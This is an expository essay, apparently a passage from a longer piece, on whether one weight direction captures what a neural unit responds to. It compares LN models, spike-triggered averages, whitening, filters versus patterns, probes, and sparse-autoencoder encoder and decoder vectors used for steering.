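# Whether a single feature direction reveals what a neural network unit responds to

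## What it means to say that a unit responds to something

A neural network, in a brain or in a computer, consists of many simple elements that pass signals to one another. Researchers often study such a network by asking what each element responds to. A *unit* is any part that yields one number for each input, such as a nerve cell with its firing rate, an artificial neuron, a channel in an image-recognition network, or a coordinate that an analysis tool computes from the network's activity. That number is the unit's activation, or response. Researchers may conclude that "this cell responds to vertical edges" or "this neuron responds to French text", and their evidence often consists of a single list of weights.

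### Directions and projections

A strip of image four pixels wide can be described by a list of four numbers, each giving how far a pixel is above or below the average grey. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Real stimuli need longer lists. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) gives the example of a colour display with only 256 pixels and a cell whose response depends on the last 200 milliseconds, which requires 11,520 entries. The activations of a layer in a language model also form a vector, with one entry per neuron.

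A *direction* is a second vector, w, in the same space. Projecting an input x onto it means multiplying each entry of x by the corresponding entry of w and adding up the products, which gives the dot product w·x. (Geometry textbooks also divide by the length of w. Since w stays the same from input to input, this changes only the scale.) The same number has another form:

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

Here |w| and |x| are the lengths, or norms, of the two vectors (the square root of the sum of their squared entries), and θ is the angle between them. With w fixed, the projection depends only on *stimulus strength* and *stimulus match*. Stimulus strength is the length |x|, which for an image is its contrast. Stimulus match is cos θ, which is 1 when the input points in the same direction as w, 0 when it is at right angles to w, and −1 when it points the opposite way.

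For example, a toy edge detector has weights w = (−1, −1, 1, 1), with |w| = 2. Dark pixels on the left and bright pixels on the right both raise the weighted sum. The detector's response equals the projection, except that negative values become zero.

| Input | Pixel values | Strength | Match | Projection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge, full contrast | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
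| Sharp edge, quarter contrast | (−0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thin bright line | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Smooth ramp, dark to bright | (−1, −1/3, 1/3, 1) | 1.49 | 0.89 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Even brightening | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed edge | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | −1 | −4 | 0 |

The faint edge is a perfect match, and the thin line is only a middling match but twice as strong. They produce the same response, so nobody could tell them apart from the response alone.

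### The linear-nonlinear unit

The toy detector is an example of a *linear-nonlinear (LN) unit*, one whose response is a fixed curve f applied to the projection of the input onto one direction:

r = f(w·x)

The model includes the curve because a nerve cell's firing rate cannot be negative or unlimited, so the response flattens at both ends. Chichilnisky uses the same formula to predict a cell's average spike count and treats the exact number of spikes on each trial as random. He notes that the length of w is arbitrary, since doubling every weight and halving the sensitivity of the curve leaves the predictions unchanged. The direction of w therefore contains all the model's information about which inputs the cell favours, which is why people speak of a unit's direction.

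The idea came from research on the retina. In the 1950s physiologists mapped retinal cells with small spots of light and found regions where a cell fired when a bright spot appeared and others where it fired when a dark one appeared. *Mapping receptive fields in primary visual cortex* (Ringach, 2004) traces the LN model to work on ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, by Rodieck and Stone in 1965 and by Enroth-Cugell and Robson in 1966. Rodieck and Stone measured responses to flashing dots and used them to explain the responses to a variety of still and moving stimuli.

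While recording from a cat's visual cortex, Hubel and Wiesel noticed by accident that a cell fired at the moving shadow of a slide's edge as they pushed the slide into their instrument. They soon found that it fired only when the line lay within a narrow range of orientations. They used the name *simple cells* for cortical cells whose receptive field (the region of the image that affects the cell) divides into separate bright-preferring and dark-preferring areas. In 1978 Movshon and colleagues showed that these cells sum light linearly up to the stage where spikes arise. Graham (2011) describes the classical account, in which a simple cell does the same computation as the toy detector on more pixels, adding and subtracting weighted amounts of stimulation and setting any negative result to zero.

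An LN model is a hypothesis about a cell and can be wrong, though it sometimes predicts the cell's responses well. In one example from Carandini, Demb and colleagues, in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a model fitted to 100 seconds of recording from a guinea pig ganglion cell accounted for 81% of the variance in the cell's firing rate under a new flickering stimulus. According to the same review, the fit would degrade quickly if almost any aspect of the stimulus changed, including contrast, and many cortical cells need more than one filter (the usual word for w in this role). *Maximally informative "stimulus energies" in the analysis of neural responses* (2012) more bluntly criticizes the habit of equating a cell's feature with a filter or template, and argues that a linear description does not simplify much for many well-known cells.

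For artificial neurons, the formula is often known because it is part of the design. A common kind computes max(0, w·x + b), where the constant b sets the threshold, so it is exactly an LN unit with respect to the layer that feeds it. It may not be an LN unit with respect to the image or sentence the network receives, because many other nonlinear functions may lie between that input and a neuron ten layers up. Whether one direction in the space of images describes such a neuron is then as open a question as it is for a cell in the cortex.

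### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Two widely used tools for studying artificial networks rest on the same operation. One is the *linear probe*, a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a labelled property from a network's activations. Neuroscientists used the method first, calling it a decoding model, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note in a survey of what the two fields share. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe the simplest case, a classifier that takes a pattern of brain activity and returns "cat" or "dog". It computes a weighted sum of the measured responses and compares it with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights to label one set of data as accurately as possible. Success on a second, independent set shows that the activity contains information about which stimulus was present.

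A *sparse autoencoder (SAE)* needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations x as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. The standard equations, as they appear in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), are

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line turns the activations into a code f(x) with many more entries than x has, and the second line rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that code. The training loss penalises reconstruction error and codes in which many entries are active at once. Each entry of the code is a *latent*. For latent i, the first equation is f_i = σ(w_i·x + b_i), a projection onto one direction followed by a function such as max(0, ·). *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) states that this projection, like any other, is a product of lengths and a cosine. A latent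 also has a second direction, its column in W_dec, along which it contributes to the reconstruction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives a latent's encoder and decoder weights separate symbols, since nothing in the equations forces them to agree. In one variant, the TopK autoencoder, only the highest-scoring latents stay active, so a latent's activity depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own.

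Published descriptions tend to move quickly from this arithmetic to claims about meaning. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which is about preventing misaligned behaviour by blocking certain latents, describes each latent as intuitively measuring "the presence of a particular learned feature". A latent does measure a projection, but whether it also measures the presence of something depends on facts that the equations don't specify.

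### Characterising a unit and reading out a concept

The question is difficult partly because a direction can serve two different tasks. In the first, a researcher starts with one unit, varies the input, and looks for a rule that predicts the unit's response. This rule is usually called an encoding model. In the second, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for a way to get from the activations of many units to a label, which is usually called a decoding model. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, observe that both starting points are common. Hubel and Wiesel started with a cell and wanted to know its feature, while the researchers who located a face area in the human brain started with a feature and looked for the activity that carries it.

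An LN unit's w describes how the input produces the response, whereas a probe's weights describe how to compute a label from the activations, which the network itself may never do. The weights (the *filter*) need not point in the direction the activations move when the concept changes (the *pattern*). A probe can also succeed without the population having much to do with the concept. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a decoder that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It would succeed on fresh recordings from the retina, which has no category of cats, because any two distinct images evoke distinct patterns there. To provide evidence about the category, the decoder would at least have to be tested on different cats and dogs.

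Even then, the labelled property may only be correlated with what the unit responds to. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which ripe apples tend to be red and unripe ones green. A decoder could predict ripeness from activity that represents only colour, but it would fail on a variety that stays green when ripe.

An SAE latent falls under both tasks, which makes them particularly easy to confuse. It is a unit, so we can describe how it responds to different texts. It is also a readout, because its encoder weights compute a number from the activations of a whole layer. A good account of which texts activate the latent most answers the first task, but people often treat it as an answer to the second.

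### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "this unit responds to X" can carry at least three claims:

1. X drives the unit more than anything else does.
2. The unit is active only when X is present.
3. The network uses the unit's activity as a sign of X.

If X is a sharp edge and the unit is the toy detector, the first claim holds among inputs of equal length, because the projection is largest where cos θ = 1, which is at the edge. Without the restriction on length there is no best input, because doubling the contrast doubles the projection. Evidence for the first claim can be quite strong in real brains. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in macaque visual areas V1 and V4, described in words the images that drove each neuron to its extremes, then generated new images from those descriptions. For most of the neurons, a model predicted that responses to the new images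 would fall in the extreme tails of the distribution for natural images. These were predictions rather than new recordings, but the result suggests that people can often put into words what drives a neuron hardest. It does not show what the neuron's moderate responses signify.

The second claim fails for the toy detector, since the smooth ramp contains no sharp edge and still produces a response of 2.67. How much this matters depends on how common ramps are. Suppose that of every hundred image patches, ten show the full-contrast edge, thirty show the ramp and sixty are evenly lit. The unit is then active for forty patches, thirty of which contain no edge. With the threshold raised to 3, the unit would no longer respond to the ramp, but it would also miss an edge at half contrast, whose projection is only 2.

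Pohl and colleagues define two measures that quantify this kind of failure. A response's *sensitivity* to a feature is I(s;r)/H(s), and its *specificity* is I(s;r)/H(r). H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. If s is "edge or no edge" and r is "active or silent", the hundred patches give a sensitivity of about 0.31 and a specificity of about 0.15, where 1 would be perfect. Pohl and colleagues caution against confusing this sensitivity with the medical kind, which is the share of true cases that a test detects. The unit's medical sensitivity would be 100%, because it never misses an edge.

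The third claim is about what happens after the unit responds, and even complete knowledge of w cannot settle it. In the classic demonstration, *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988), Lehky and Sejnowski trained an artificial network to work out the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading. Units in the trained network developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of cortical cells that physiologists commonly believed to be edge or bar detectors. A physiologist who tested these units with bars and edges could reasonably have called them bar and edge detectors, even though the network's task was to find curvature. This shows that the same receptive field is compatible with quite different uses, though it does not prove that the cortical cells have been misnamed. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one must also look at a unit's *projective field*, the connections it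 makes to later stages.

Claims about use are causal, so testing them requires intervention. In the best-known case, which Pohl and colleagues cite, Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons in a monkey's brain that shared a preferred direction of motion, and the monkey's reports of what it saw shifted towards that direction. Correlation would not have been enough, because activity can spill over into a neighbouring area and vary there with both the stimulus and the animal's choice without contributing to the choice. Intervention is far easier in artificial networks, as He and colleagues point out, because a researcher can alter activations precisely and watch the output.

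The three claims are not fully independent. If a unit is silent whenever X is absent, then its strongest inputs must all contain X, so the second claim more or less implies the first. The first does not imply the second, as the ramp shows. The third can also be true without the second, because a later stage may combine many ambiguous units and still reliably determine whether X is present.

A direction determines which input of a given strength scores highest, but not how often other inputs score nearly as high or what the rest of the network does with the score. What must be true of a unit, its inputs and the network around it for one direction to support each of the three claims?

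## Estimating the direction and knowing which direction it is

A researcher must estimate the direction before testing any of these claims. Different methods can give estimates tens of degrees apart for the same unit, even with unlimited data. Part of this disagreement is bias, and the rest arises because some methods estimate how the unit computes its response, while others estimate what the inputs tend to look like when it responds.

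### Weights and gradients

For an artificial neuron that computes max(0, w·x + b), the model file contains w, so there is no need to estimate it. Some differences in w may still have no effect on the neuron's responses. If two entries x₁ and x₂ are always equal, for example, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all produce the same responses.

A neuron many layers up has no weights on the pixels or words that enter the network. Researchers often use the *input gradient* instead, the list of rates at which the response changes when each entry of the input changes slightly. For an LN unit it is

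∇r = f′(w·x) w

where f′ is the slope of the response curve. The gradient points along w wherever the curve rises and is zero wherever the curve is flat, so a gradient of zero at one silent input is no evidence about w. For other units the gradient turns from one input to the next. If r = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), for example, the gradient is (1, 0) where only x₁ is positive, (0, 1) where only x₂ is positive, and (1, 1) where both are. A single gradient describes the response close to a single input, and it's worth computing a few more before calling it the unit's direction.

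### The spike-triggered average

Physiologists cannot look up the weights of a nerve cell, so they show it random stimuli and work backwards from the responses. The *spike-triggered average* (STA) is the mean of the inputs weighted by the response they evoke, minus the overall mean input:

STA = E[r x] / E[r] − E[x]

Here E means the average over all inputs. If the cell fires once or stays silent, the STA is the mean of the stimuli that made it fire minus the mean of all stimuli.

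Suppose the stimuli are Gaussian white noise, meaning that every entry varies independently around zero, following a bell curve of the same width. Plotted as points, such stimuli form a round cloud with no preferred direction. Split each one into a part along w and a remainder at right angles to it, with ŵ = w/|w| and z = ŵ·x:

x = z ŵ + x⊥

In a round Gaussian cloud, x⊥ is independent of z and averages zero. An LN unit's response depends only on z, so multiplying by r and averaging gives

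E[r x] = E[r z] ŵ + E[r] E[x⊥] = E[r z] ŵ

The STA is therefore (E[r z] / E[r]) ŵ, which is parallel to w. The response curve affects only its length, but if the unit responds equally to x and −x, E[r z] is zero and so is the STA, however selective the unit is. Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, simulated an LN unit with 120,000 random stimuli, and the STA had a correlation of 0.990 with the true filter.

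Most stimuli outside such experiments are correlated. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similarly bright, and neurons in the same layer of a network tend to vary together. Let C be the covariance matrix of the inputs, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ. Write u for the projection w·x. The covariance between x and u is Cw and the variance of u is wᵀCw, so we can split each input as

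x = (Cw / wᵀCw) u + e

The remainder e has no correlation with u by construction, and for Gaussian inputs that makes the two independent. The same averaging step as before then gives

STA = k Cw, with k = E[r u] / (E[r] wᵀCw)

The average now points along Cw. For example, a unit with w = (1, 0) ignores its second pixel. If both pixels have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, then Cw = (1, 0.8), which is 38.7 degrees away from w. The second pixel gets a large entry because it is usually bright whenever the first is bright enough to drive the unit. More data would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

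### Whitening and its cost

The correction is to multiply the average by the inverse of C. In the example,

C⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

If the inputs have covariance matrix C = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and the response-weighted average of the stimuli is (1, 0.8), multiplying that average by C⁻¹ gives (1, 0), the true filter. This procedure is called *whitening* because it undoes the correlations that distinguish the inputs from white noise. A researcher can also whiten the stimuli themselves, replacing each x with C^(−1/2)x, and compute the average from those. That average must then be multiplied by C^(−1/2) again to give a filter on the original pixels. Without this second step, the result is (0.89, 0.45), which is still 26.6 degrees from the true filter.

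Linear regression gives the same direction as whitening the STA. The least-squares weights for predicting r from x are C⁻¹Cov(x, r), and Cov(x, r) is E[r] times the STA. So for Gaussian inputs, fitting a straight line gives the right direction even when the unit's response curve is bent. Integration by parts shows that, for Gaussian inputs, C⁻¹Cov(x, r) also equals the average gradient E[∇r], whether or not the unit is an LN unit. For r = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), whitening or regression therefore gives (1, 1), the direction of the average gradient, although the gradients at different inputs point in several directions.

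Whitening makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the unit with w = (1, 0) fires at random at the rate e^(w·x). The stimuli that evoke its spikes then have a Gaussian distribution with mean Cw and the same covariance, C, as the full set of stimuli. An average over N spikes has error covariance C/N, which whitening changes to C⁻¹/N. The stimuli vary a lot along (1, 1), where the pixels agree (variance 1.8), and little along (1, −1), where they differ (variance 0.2). With 400 spikes, the standard error along (1, −1) is 0.02 before whitening and 0.11 afterwards. If the correlation between the pixels were 0.99, the error after whitening would be 0.5, half the length of the filter.

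Natural images vary little along many directions. Edelson, Setayeshgar and colleagues (2025), in *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation*, imitated natural scenes by starting from patterns whose amplitude is inversely proportional to spatial frequency. In such patterns, detail ten times finer has a hundredth of the variance, so whitening magnifies errors most in the finest detail of the estimated filter. Typical signs of this are a speckled filter and different estimates from two halves of the data.

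Ridge regression reduces the noise by replacing C⁻¹ with (C + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. This stops the correction from dividing by very small variances, but brings back some of the original bias. In the two-pixel example, the estimate is 9.9 degrees off with λ = 0.1 and 30.5 degrees off with λ = 1. As λ grows, the estimate approaches the direction of the uncorrected average, which is 38.7 degrees off. A heavily regularised regression gives a blend of Cw and w, so it is sensible to check how far the estimated direction turns as λ changes.

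### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Whitening corrects for correlations, but this does not guarantee that the remainder is independent of the projection, as the derivation requires. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, warn that natural stimuli have strong correlations and intensities that are not symmetrical around their mean, and that these properties can bias receptive field estimates.

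Even when inputs are symmetrical, the average of those that make a unit fire can point away from its filter w. Let two pixels each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance, and let w = (2, 1). The pixels have equal variance and no correlation, so C is the identity matrix and whitening changes nothing. The four possible inputs have projections of 3, 1, −1 and −3. A unit that fires when the projection exceeds 0 responds to (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose average is (1, 0), 26.6 degrees from w. If the threshold rises to 2 and the filter stays the same, only (1, 1) makes the unit fire, and the average is 18.4 degrees from w on the other side. With many independent pixels of similar weight, the projection becomes nearly Gaussian and this bias shrinks, but that doesn't happen when a few inputs dominate the filter.

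If the estimated direction turns when the researcher changes the stimuli, the cause may be this kind of bias or a change in the unit itself. Edelson and colleagues found that the unit itself changed in the case of H1, a blowfly neuron that responds to motion across a wide field of view. They moved a pattern at randomly varying speeds and averaged the velocity in the milliseconds around each spike. The velocities were Gaussian white noise, so for an LN unit the average should have been proportional to its filter. At higher contrast, the cell became more sensitive to velocity and combined it over a shorter period. The average at a contrast of 0.25 also depended on the range of contrasts in that half-hour block of the experiment, shrinking as the range widened.

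A change in the length of the average could come from the response curve, since k depends on that curve, but a change in the average's shape means that the direction has moved. The variation was orderly, with most of it along a single dimension, but a filter measured in such a cell still depends on the recording conditions.

### Filters and patterns

The direction Cw describes how the inputs change on average when the response changes, so using it as an estimate of w is an error. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this distinction in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, for researchers who were reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. They point out that a surgeon who used such a map to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

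Their simplest example has two recording channels. The first picks up a signal of interest s together with a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the distractor:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). But if s increases by 1, x₁ increases by 1 and x₂ stays the same, so the pattern is (1, 0). The second channel contains none of the signal, but its weight is equal in magnitude to the first channel's because subtracting it cancels the distractor. A better classifier would have the same weights.

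Haufe and colleagues prove that any linear filter has a unique corresponding pattern, provided that whatever the pattern leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the filter's output. For a single filter with output ŝ = w·x, the pattern is

a = Cw / Var(ŝ)

In the two-channel case, with s and d independent, C(1, −1) = (Var(s), 0), and dividing by Var(s) gives (1, 0). The same multiplication by C turned a unit's filter into its spike-triggered average (STA), so the uncorrected STA is a pattern and the whitened STA is a filter.

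The same argument applies to labelled classes. Let y be 1 for inputs that contain a concept and 0 for the others, let p be the share that contain it, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the two class means. Then

Cov(x, y) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Like the STA, the difference of class means is therefore a covariance between the inputs and a variable. For a unit that either fires or stays silent, the STA equals (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where p is the probability of firing and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean inputs for firing and silence. Fisher's discriminant, the standard linear rule for separating two classes with the same covariance, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ. The result, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), is a filter. Replacing Σ with the overall covariance C would change the filter's length but not its direction.

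Fisher's discriminant can point in a very different direction from the difference between the class means. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in the first channel. Noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the discriminant points along (1, 2), 63.4 degrees from the mean difference. It gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, and it is the best possible classifier for these data. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

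To see how much this matters with more channels, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets on an 8-by-8 grid, made up of 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise. The weights of an ordinary linear classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. Two forms of regularisation raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. After conversion to patterns, all the classifiers scored between 0.96 and 0.99, and so did the plain covariance of each channel with the label. (Using each channel's correlation with the label gave 0.87, because dividing by a channel's standard deviation shrinks the entries where the distractor is strong.)

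The filters also had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. These weights were stable enough across datasets that they would have been statistically significant. Stability and significance are therefore poor checks on whether a channel contains the signal. Sparsity is also a poor check, because a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is present in many channels.

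The correct answer is unknown for real recordings, but physics provides a partial check. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of the brain's alpha rhythm from scalp recordings of a person resting with closed eyes. They then tried to fit each component's pattern and filter with the electric field of one small source in the brain. The fitted fields had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the filters.

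Patterns can also mislead when the signal is correlated with something else. Suppose s and d each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The covariance of the two channels with s is then (1.5, 0.5), so the second channel appears in the pattern although s has no direct effect on it. The filter (1, −1) still recovers s perfectly. Haufe and colleagues accept that patterns include correlated processes, but argue that such a channel is at least statistically related to the signal, whereas a filter can give weight to a channel that isn't. That argument is reasonable for mapping the brain, but less reassuring for someone who wants to change only one thing by adding the vector to a network's activations.

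### Concept vectors and probes

The same choice arises for *concept activation vectors*, directions in a layer's activations that stand for a human concept, such as a sticking plaster in photographs of skin. Researchers usually use a filter, the weights of a linear probe for the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared this filter with a pattern computed from the covariance of the activations with the label. For a yes-or-no label, this pattern is the difference of class means.

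To test the vectors, they inserted concepts into the data themselves. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single body part. This let them run the same image with and without the concept and record how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, and for all three datasets, the pattern was closer to this change than the filter was, though the filter was better at separating the two classes of images.

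The test somewhat favours patterns, because it defines the true direction as the change in activations when the concept appears, which is what a pattern estimates. It still shows that a probe can classify better while pointing further from that change. Pahde and colleagues also identify the scale of the activations as a cause. If someone multiplies the activation that contains the signal by 1,000, the classifier needs a smaller weight on it, so the filter points further from the signal. Rescaling the activations before training brought the filters closer to the concept direction, but the patterns were still closer.

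Using a filter instead of a pattern as the concept vector can change the conclusion about what a network uses. A method called TCAV computes the dot product of the concept vector and the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations, then counts how often the result is positive. Suppose the activations are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the concept, and the output depends only on x₂, with gradient (0, 1). The pattern (1, 0), which describes how the activations change with s, gives a dot product of 0. This is correct, since changing s has no effect on the output. The filter (1, −1), which recovers s from the activations, gives −1, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the concept suppresses the output. The gradient already describes how the output depends on the activations, so the concept vector has to describe how the activations change with the concept.

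A trained probe is usually the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present, though its accuracy should be compared with accuracy on a control task that has arbitrary labels. The mean difference is the better starting point for representing, adding or removing the concept, as long as the two classes differ in little else. If photographs with plasters also tended to be brighter, the mean difference would include brightness, and adding it would shift the network's representation toward brightness as well. Pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept avoid this problem, which is why Pahde and colleagues could use them as their standard.

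### Encoder and decoder directions

The two-channel example also shows why an SAE latent's encoder and decoder vectors should differ. Written as a sum of features, the recording is

x = s (1, 0) + d (1, 1)

The decoder vectors are (1, 0) for s and (1, 1) for d. To recover both features exactly, the encoder vectors must be (1, −1) for s and (0, 1) for d. Each feature's encoder and decoder vectors are 45 degrees apart (cosine 0.71). The dot product of the activations with the decoder vector of s is s + d, so a latent that used this vector to detect s would be active when only d was present. Adding the encoder vector of s to the activations raises s by 2 and lowers d by 1, while adding the decoder vector raises s by 1 and doesn't change d. The encoder vector is therefore the right one for detecting a feature, and the decoder vector is the right one for intervening on it.

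A researcher who judged an intervention by the encoder's reading would mistakenly choose the encoder direction, which also disturbs d. A push of length 1 raises that reading by 1.41 along the encoder direction and by only 1 along the decoder direction.

A real SAE has many more latents than dimensions, so its encoder cannot be the inverse of its decoder. The comparison with filters and patterns still holds approximately. For a given set of codes, the decoder that minimises squared reconstruction error is the least-squares regression of the activations on the codes. Haufe and colleagues propose the same kind of regression to obtain patterns when the filter is nonlinear. A decoder vector therefore estimates how the activations change with one latent while the others stay fixed. Averaging the activations weighted by that latent's activity gives a different result, because the average also includes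 the effects of other latents that tend to be active at the same time.

Recent work on *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, generally follows this division. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, describes the encoder as discriminative and the decoder as generative, and uses the decoder vectors to represent features. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses both the encoder and the decoder to steer image models. Its method uses the encoder to pick the k most active latents for an image, multiplies their activities cᵢ by a factor γ greater than 1, decodes the result, and subtracts the ordinary reconstruction. Because decoding is linear, this leaves (γ − 1) Σ cᵢdᵢ, a sum of decoder vectors dᵢ weighted by the encoder's activities.

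How well the encoder and decoder vectors agree varies between latents. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) computes the cosine between them as a candidate predictor of unwanted effects, along with how close each decoder vector is to its nearest neighbours. A low cosine does not prove that a latent is bad; in the two-channel example, it is well below 1 because the encoder must not respond to an overlapping feature.

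The best direction for intervention may still do little if the latent has little influence on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts latents by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output, and reports that successful steering depends on choosing the right ones. A label based on the texts that most activate a latent describes what the encoder detects, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) distinguishes such a label from a causal claim. It adds multiples of a decoder vector at every position in the text and compares the effects with those of random directions, using five random vectors at six settings and fifty at one of them. This comparison is needed because large additions may disrupt a model whatever their direction. At one setting, steering a single latent made the activation vectors 1.57 times as long.

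Successful steering doesn't show that a latent detects one concept either. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), the intervention combines several decoder vectors, some with negative coefficients, although the encoder never produces negative activities. The paper therefore presents its experiment as a test of whether a few decoder directions can produce a useful intervention, and says that this does not establish that one naturally active feature represents one meaningful concept.

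The table sets out what each method estimates and the conditions under which its result is easy to misread.

| Method | What it estimates | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Unit's weights | The exact filter on the layer directly below | The inputs never vary along part of w, or the reader takes w for a pattern |
| Input gradient | The filter near one input | The response curve is flat there, or the gradient turns between inputs |
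| Spike-triggered average, uncorrected | A pattern, Cw for Gaussian inputs; equal to w in direction if they are white | The reader takes it for the filter although the inputs are correlated, or the response is the same for x and −x |
| Whitened average or linear regression | The filter w of an LN unit, or the average gradient of other units, for Gaussian inputs | There are few data along low-variance directions, regularisation is heavy, or the inputs are not Gaussian |
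| Trained linear probe, including Fisher's discriminant | A filter that predicts the label | The reader takes large weights as a sign that those neurons contain the concept, or uses the weights for steering |
| Difference of class means | The pattern of the label | The classes also differ in something else, or the researcher needs the most accurate detector |
| SAE encoder vector | The filter that computes the latent's score | The researcher adds it to the activations and disturbs overlapping features |
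| SAE decoder vector | The latent's contribution to the reconstruction, a pattern with other latents fixed | The researcher uses it as a detector, or assumes that the latent must affect the output |

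## Testing whether one direction and one response curve are enough

Averaging and regression return a direction for almost any unit, including units that no single direction describes. For r = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), regression gives the direction (1, 1), which doesn't show that the gradient's direction changes between inputs. A researcher has to use a direction to predict the unit's responses to find out whether that direction is enough.

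### Checking the prediction

The check that Carandini and colleagues describe for retinal cells works, with small additions, for any unit:

1. Project each input onto the estimated direction.
2. Group the projections into narrow bins, and plot the mean and the spread of the responses in each bin.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the means. This is the estimate of the response curve f.
4. Keep the direction and the curve fixed, and predict the responses to new inputs, some of them of a different kind.

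The spread matters as much as the mean. Write z for the projection and m(z) for the mean response to all inputs with that projection. The variance of the response then has two parts:

Var(r) = Var(m(z)) + E[Var(r | z)]

No curve on this direction can account for more of the response variance than Var(m(z)). The remaining variance is the average variance within a bin. An artificial unit has no noise, so it always responds identically to the same input. If inputs with the same projection produce different responses, the response must depend on something besides the projection.

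For the two-pixel unit with white Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the best curve on the direction (1, 1) accounts for 85% of the variance in the response. However, the inputs (0, 0) and (2, −2) both have a projection of 0, and the unit's responses to them are 0 and 2. Among inputs with projections in a narrow bin around 0, the mean response is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The model captures none of the variation in response on a new set of inputs in which the second pixel is always the negative of the first. Every projection is then 0, so the model always predicts 0.56, while the true response equals the absolute value of either pixel.

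Spread within a bin can also come from the bin's width or from an error in the estimated direction. If the curve rises by 1 for each unit of projection, even a perfect LN unit's responses have a standard deviation of 0.14 within bins 0.5 wide. Narrower bins reduce this spread, but they don't remove the spread caused by an error in the direction. With white noise and an estimate 10 degrees off, the true projection's standard deviation within each bin is still 17% of its overall standard deviation. It is therefore worth improving the estimate before deciding that a unit needs several directions.

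For artificial units, gradients can settle the matter. The gradient of an LN unit always lies along the line of w, so if the gradients at two inputs lie along different lines, no single direction will do. To count the directions, compute the matrix

G = E[∇r ∇rᵀ]

and find its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Each has an eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix stretches it, and the number of nonzero eigenvalues is the number of directions the unit needs. For the two-pixel unit, G = [1/2, 1/4; 1/4, 1/2]. Its eigenvalues are 3/4 along (1, 1) and 1/4 along (1, −1), so the unit needs two.

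Nerve cells are noisy, and physiologists have to repeat the same stimulus to learn how much of the spread in responses is noise. Assuming a standard amount of noise can hide the failure of a single direction and response curve. LN models commonly treat spikes as a Poisson process, in which the variance of the count equals its mean, but Carandini and colleagues point out that retinal ganglion cells are much more regular. When a stimulus evokes nine spikes on average, the standard deviation across repeats is about one spike, where a Poisson process would give three. Suppose a bin of stimuli with similar projections evokes counts with a mean and variance of nine. Under the Poisson assumption, all of that variance is noise, but if the variance across repeats is only one, eight-ninths of it comes from something the projection leaves out.

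### How well LN models predict visual neurons

The guinea pig ganglion cell whose LN model explained 81% of the variance was a favourable case, because the test stimulus had the same contrast and mean brightness as the stimulus used to fit the model. When contrast rises, such a cell's filter becomes weaker and covers a shorter time. The old response curve often still works, but the researcher needs a new filter for each contrast, and contrast changes constantly in a natural film.

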